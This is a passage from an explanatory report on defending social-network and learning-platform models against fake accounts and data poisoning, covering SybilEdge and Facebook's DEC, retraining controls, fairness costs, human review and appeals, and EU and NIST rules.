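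$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_j \frac{r_j^F \, a_j^F}{r_j^R \, a_j^R}.$$

For a rejected request, $1 - a$ replaces $a$. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a new account sends requests to three people who each accept 80% of requests from real users and 20% from fakes. If fake and real senders are equally likely to choose these people, each rejection multiplies the odds that the account is fake by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three rejections raise the probability that it is fake from 5% to 77%. An acceptance from someone who accepts everybody leaves the odds unchanged, so it doesn't help an attacker.

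SybilEdge gives less weight to recipients with a short record. Suppose someone has accepted all eight requests from real users and rejected both requests from fakes. Taken literally, this record implies that anyone they accept is real. SybilEdge therefore adds imaginary requests from both kinds of sender and assumes the person accepts them at their overall rate of 80%. With ten from each kind, the estimated acceptance rates are 16/18 for real users and 8/12 for fakes. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the sender is real by only 1.33. This also limits how much an attacker's new accounts can make one another look real.

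In a test on past data from Facebook accounts at most seven days old, the method reached an AUC of 0.91 for accounts that had sent more than 15 requests. Counting rejections alone generally gave less than 0.7. A version that used the recipients' responses but ignored whom the account had chosen reached 0.80. This version is harder to manipulate, because an attacker can choose recipients whom fake accounts rarely approach.

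### Combining different kinds of evidence

At Facebook, DEC examines accounts that have passed earlier checks, such as rules against sending friend requests too quickly. Xu and colleagues estimate that abusive accounts made up 3.8% of accounts with DEC and would have made up 5.2% without it.

An additional detector helps less if it misses the same accounts as the others. With its threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, DEC found 98% of the abusive accounts in a sample of all accounts, but only 50% in a sample of accounts that had passed the earlier checks. Accounts that evade one detector thus tend to be hard for the next one to catch, even when the two use different data.

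Using different kinds of data can still force an attacker to fake more things at once. An attacker trying to evade both DEC and the TIES model of Noorshams and colleagues, for example, would have to imitate a real account's surroundings as well as its history of interactions. Xu and colleagues argue that a group of fake accounts linked only to each other would look suspicious, and that linking them to real users would bring those users' data into DEC's calculation. They also considered an attacker who tries to get a real person flagged by sending them friend requests from abusive accounts. DEC ignores requests that the person has not accepted, and a single link to an abusive account is not enough to flag them.

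### Controlling the data used for retraining

A platform can wait before it trains on new data, then leave out anything from accounts it has removed in the meantime. At the five-week removal rates that NATO StratCom COE measured, an attacker would need 5.6 times as many accounts on X to have the same number left, but only 1.04 times as many on TikTok. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on how well the platform detects fake accounts during it. The delay also makes the model slower to learn about new interests or newly published exercises.

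To remove false data, the platform has to know where it came from. It can record which account supplied each attribute or link, when it did so, and whether the owner typed the value or someone else confirmed it. When staff find a fake account, they can delete its likes or answers and retrain the model to remove their effect from its weights. Such records cannot establish that a value is true; for example, they can show that a learner submitted an answer, but not whether the learner copied it.

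Training labels need separate protection. DEC uses user reports only in the rough first stage of training. In the second stage, Facebook employees label randomly drawn accounts, so an attacker cannot choose which accounts they see. Xu and colleagues were also experimenting with using fewer examples from each large attack, so that no single attacker would have too much influence on the model.

### Showing users less detail

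A platform can make attacks harder to test by showing less detailed outputs. In the invented example about Ravi and Sofia, Ravi's false answer raised Sofia's estimated mastery from 0.73 to 0.82. If the program showed "secure" for anything above 0.7, the display would not change. Broad categories would also hide the exact mastery values that Hou and colleagues' membership inference attack uses. But honest learners would see less of their own progress, and the program's choice of the next exercise could still reveal something about the estimate.

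Attacks such as *Dagger* can copy a model using only its predicted classes and few queries, so a platform cannot reliably prevent copying by hiding probabilities or limiting queries.

### What these controls cost honest users

New members bear much of the burden of these defenses. Before running SybilRank, Tuenti excluded very recent accounts because their weak connections would have made many real users look fake. Reducing the weight of new accounts has a similar drawback. If a whole class joins a learning platform in September, every pupil's classmates are new too, so the model has little evidence about any of them.

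Device checks can be unfair to people who share devices. DEC's data includes the devices and internet addresses that accounts use. On a learning platform, a rule that allowed only a few accounts per device could block a class that shares tablets, and two siblings using one computer could look like one person cheating with a second account. School-issued accounts avoid much of this problem because the school already knows who its pupils are. Phone verification would be a poor substitute because some children do not have a phone.

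Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people when it runs on a large network. If 90% of SybilRank's 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, about 20,000 belonged to real users. DEC's precision stayed at or above 97% during a month of measurements, but at 97%, a detector that flagged 100 million accounts would be wrong about three million of them.

How to handle some of these mistakes is also a policy question. Many of the real users whom SybilEdge flagged had sent large numbers of unwanted friend requests, and *Friend or Faux* says that flagging them may be desirable. A platform might reasonably limit how quickly these users can send requests, but it would be wrong to delete their accounts as fake.

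Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Attackers often give fake accounts a young age, so a model could learn to treat youth as a sign of a fake account. Facebook removed age, gender and country from DEC's direct inputs for this reason. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups they checked, but they warn that differences could appear after retraining.

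### Human review and appeals

Cao and colleagues concluded that staff should inspect an account before suspending it, because no detector of this kind was accurate enough to use without human review. At Tuenti, one employee reviewed 250 to 350 reports an hour, or one every 10 to 14 seconds. Such a quick check may catch an obvious mistake but leaves little time for a difficult case.

Facebook lets people whom DEC has flagged complete a challenge or ask for human review. A platform can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. It might begin with a CAPTCHA or a lower rate limit, and delete the account only after a person has examined it. A learning platform can respond more mildly by leaving disputed answers out of training while the pupil continues to use the program. A teacher who knows the pupil could then decide whether the answers look genuine.

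Attackers can use appeals too. Xu and colleagues warn that anyone who could cause many incorrect human labels might interfere with DEC, so a platform should be cautious about training on every successful appeal.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists several uses in education, including deciding on admissions and evaluating learning outcomes, even when the results are only used to guide a person's learning. A school's tutoring program that uses estimated mastery to choose the next exercise could therefore be high-risk, while a course recommender on a commercial website probably would not be.

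Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not prescribe a particular defence or a minimum score under attack, so a provider has to justify its own choice of tests and controls.

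These duties do not apply yet. For the systems in Annex III, the starting date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

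The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies more directly to social media. Article 34 requires platforms designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their services' systemic risks at least once a year. They must consider how deliberate manipulation, including inauthentic or automated use, affects those risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Article 20 lets users of all but the smallest platforms challenge an account suspension for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint using automation alone.

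The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (2025). For models that make predictions, it distinguishes evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and it classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. Model extraction and membership inference count as privacy attacks. A platform can use these categories to check whether its risk assessment covers every place where an outsider can influence or observe the model, but the taxonomy does not set a level of robustness that a GNN must reach.
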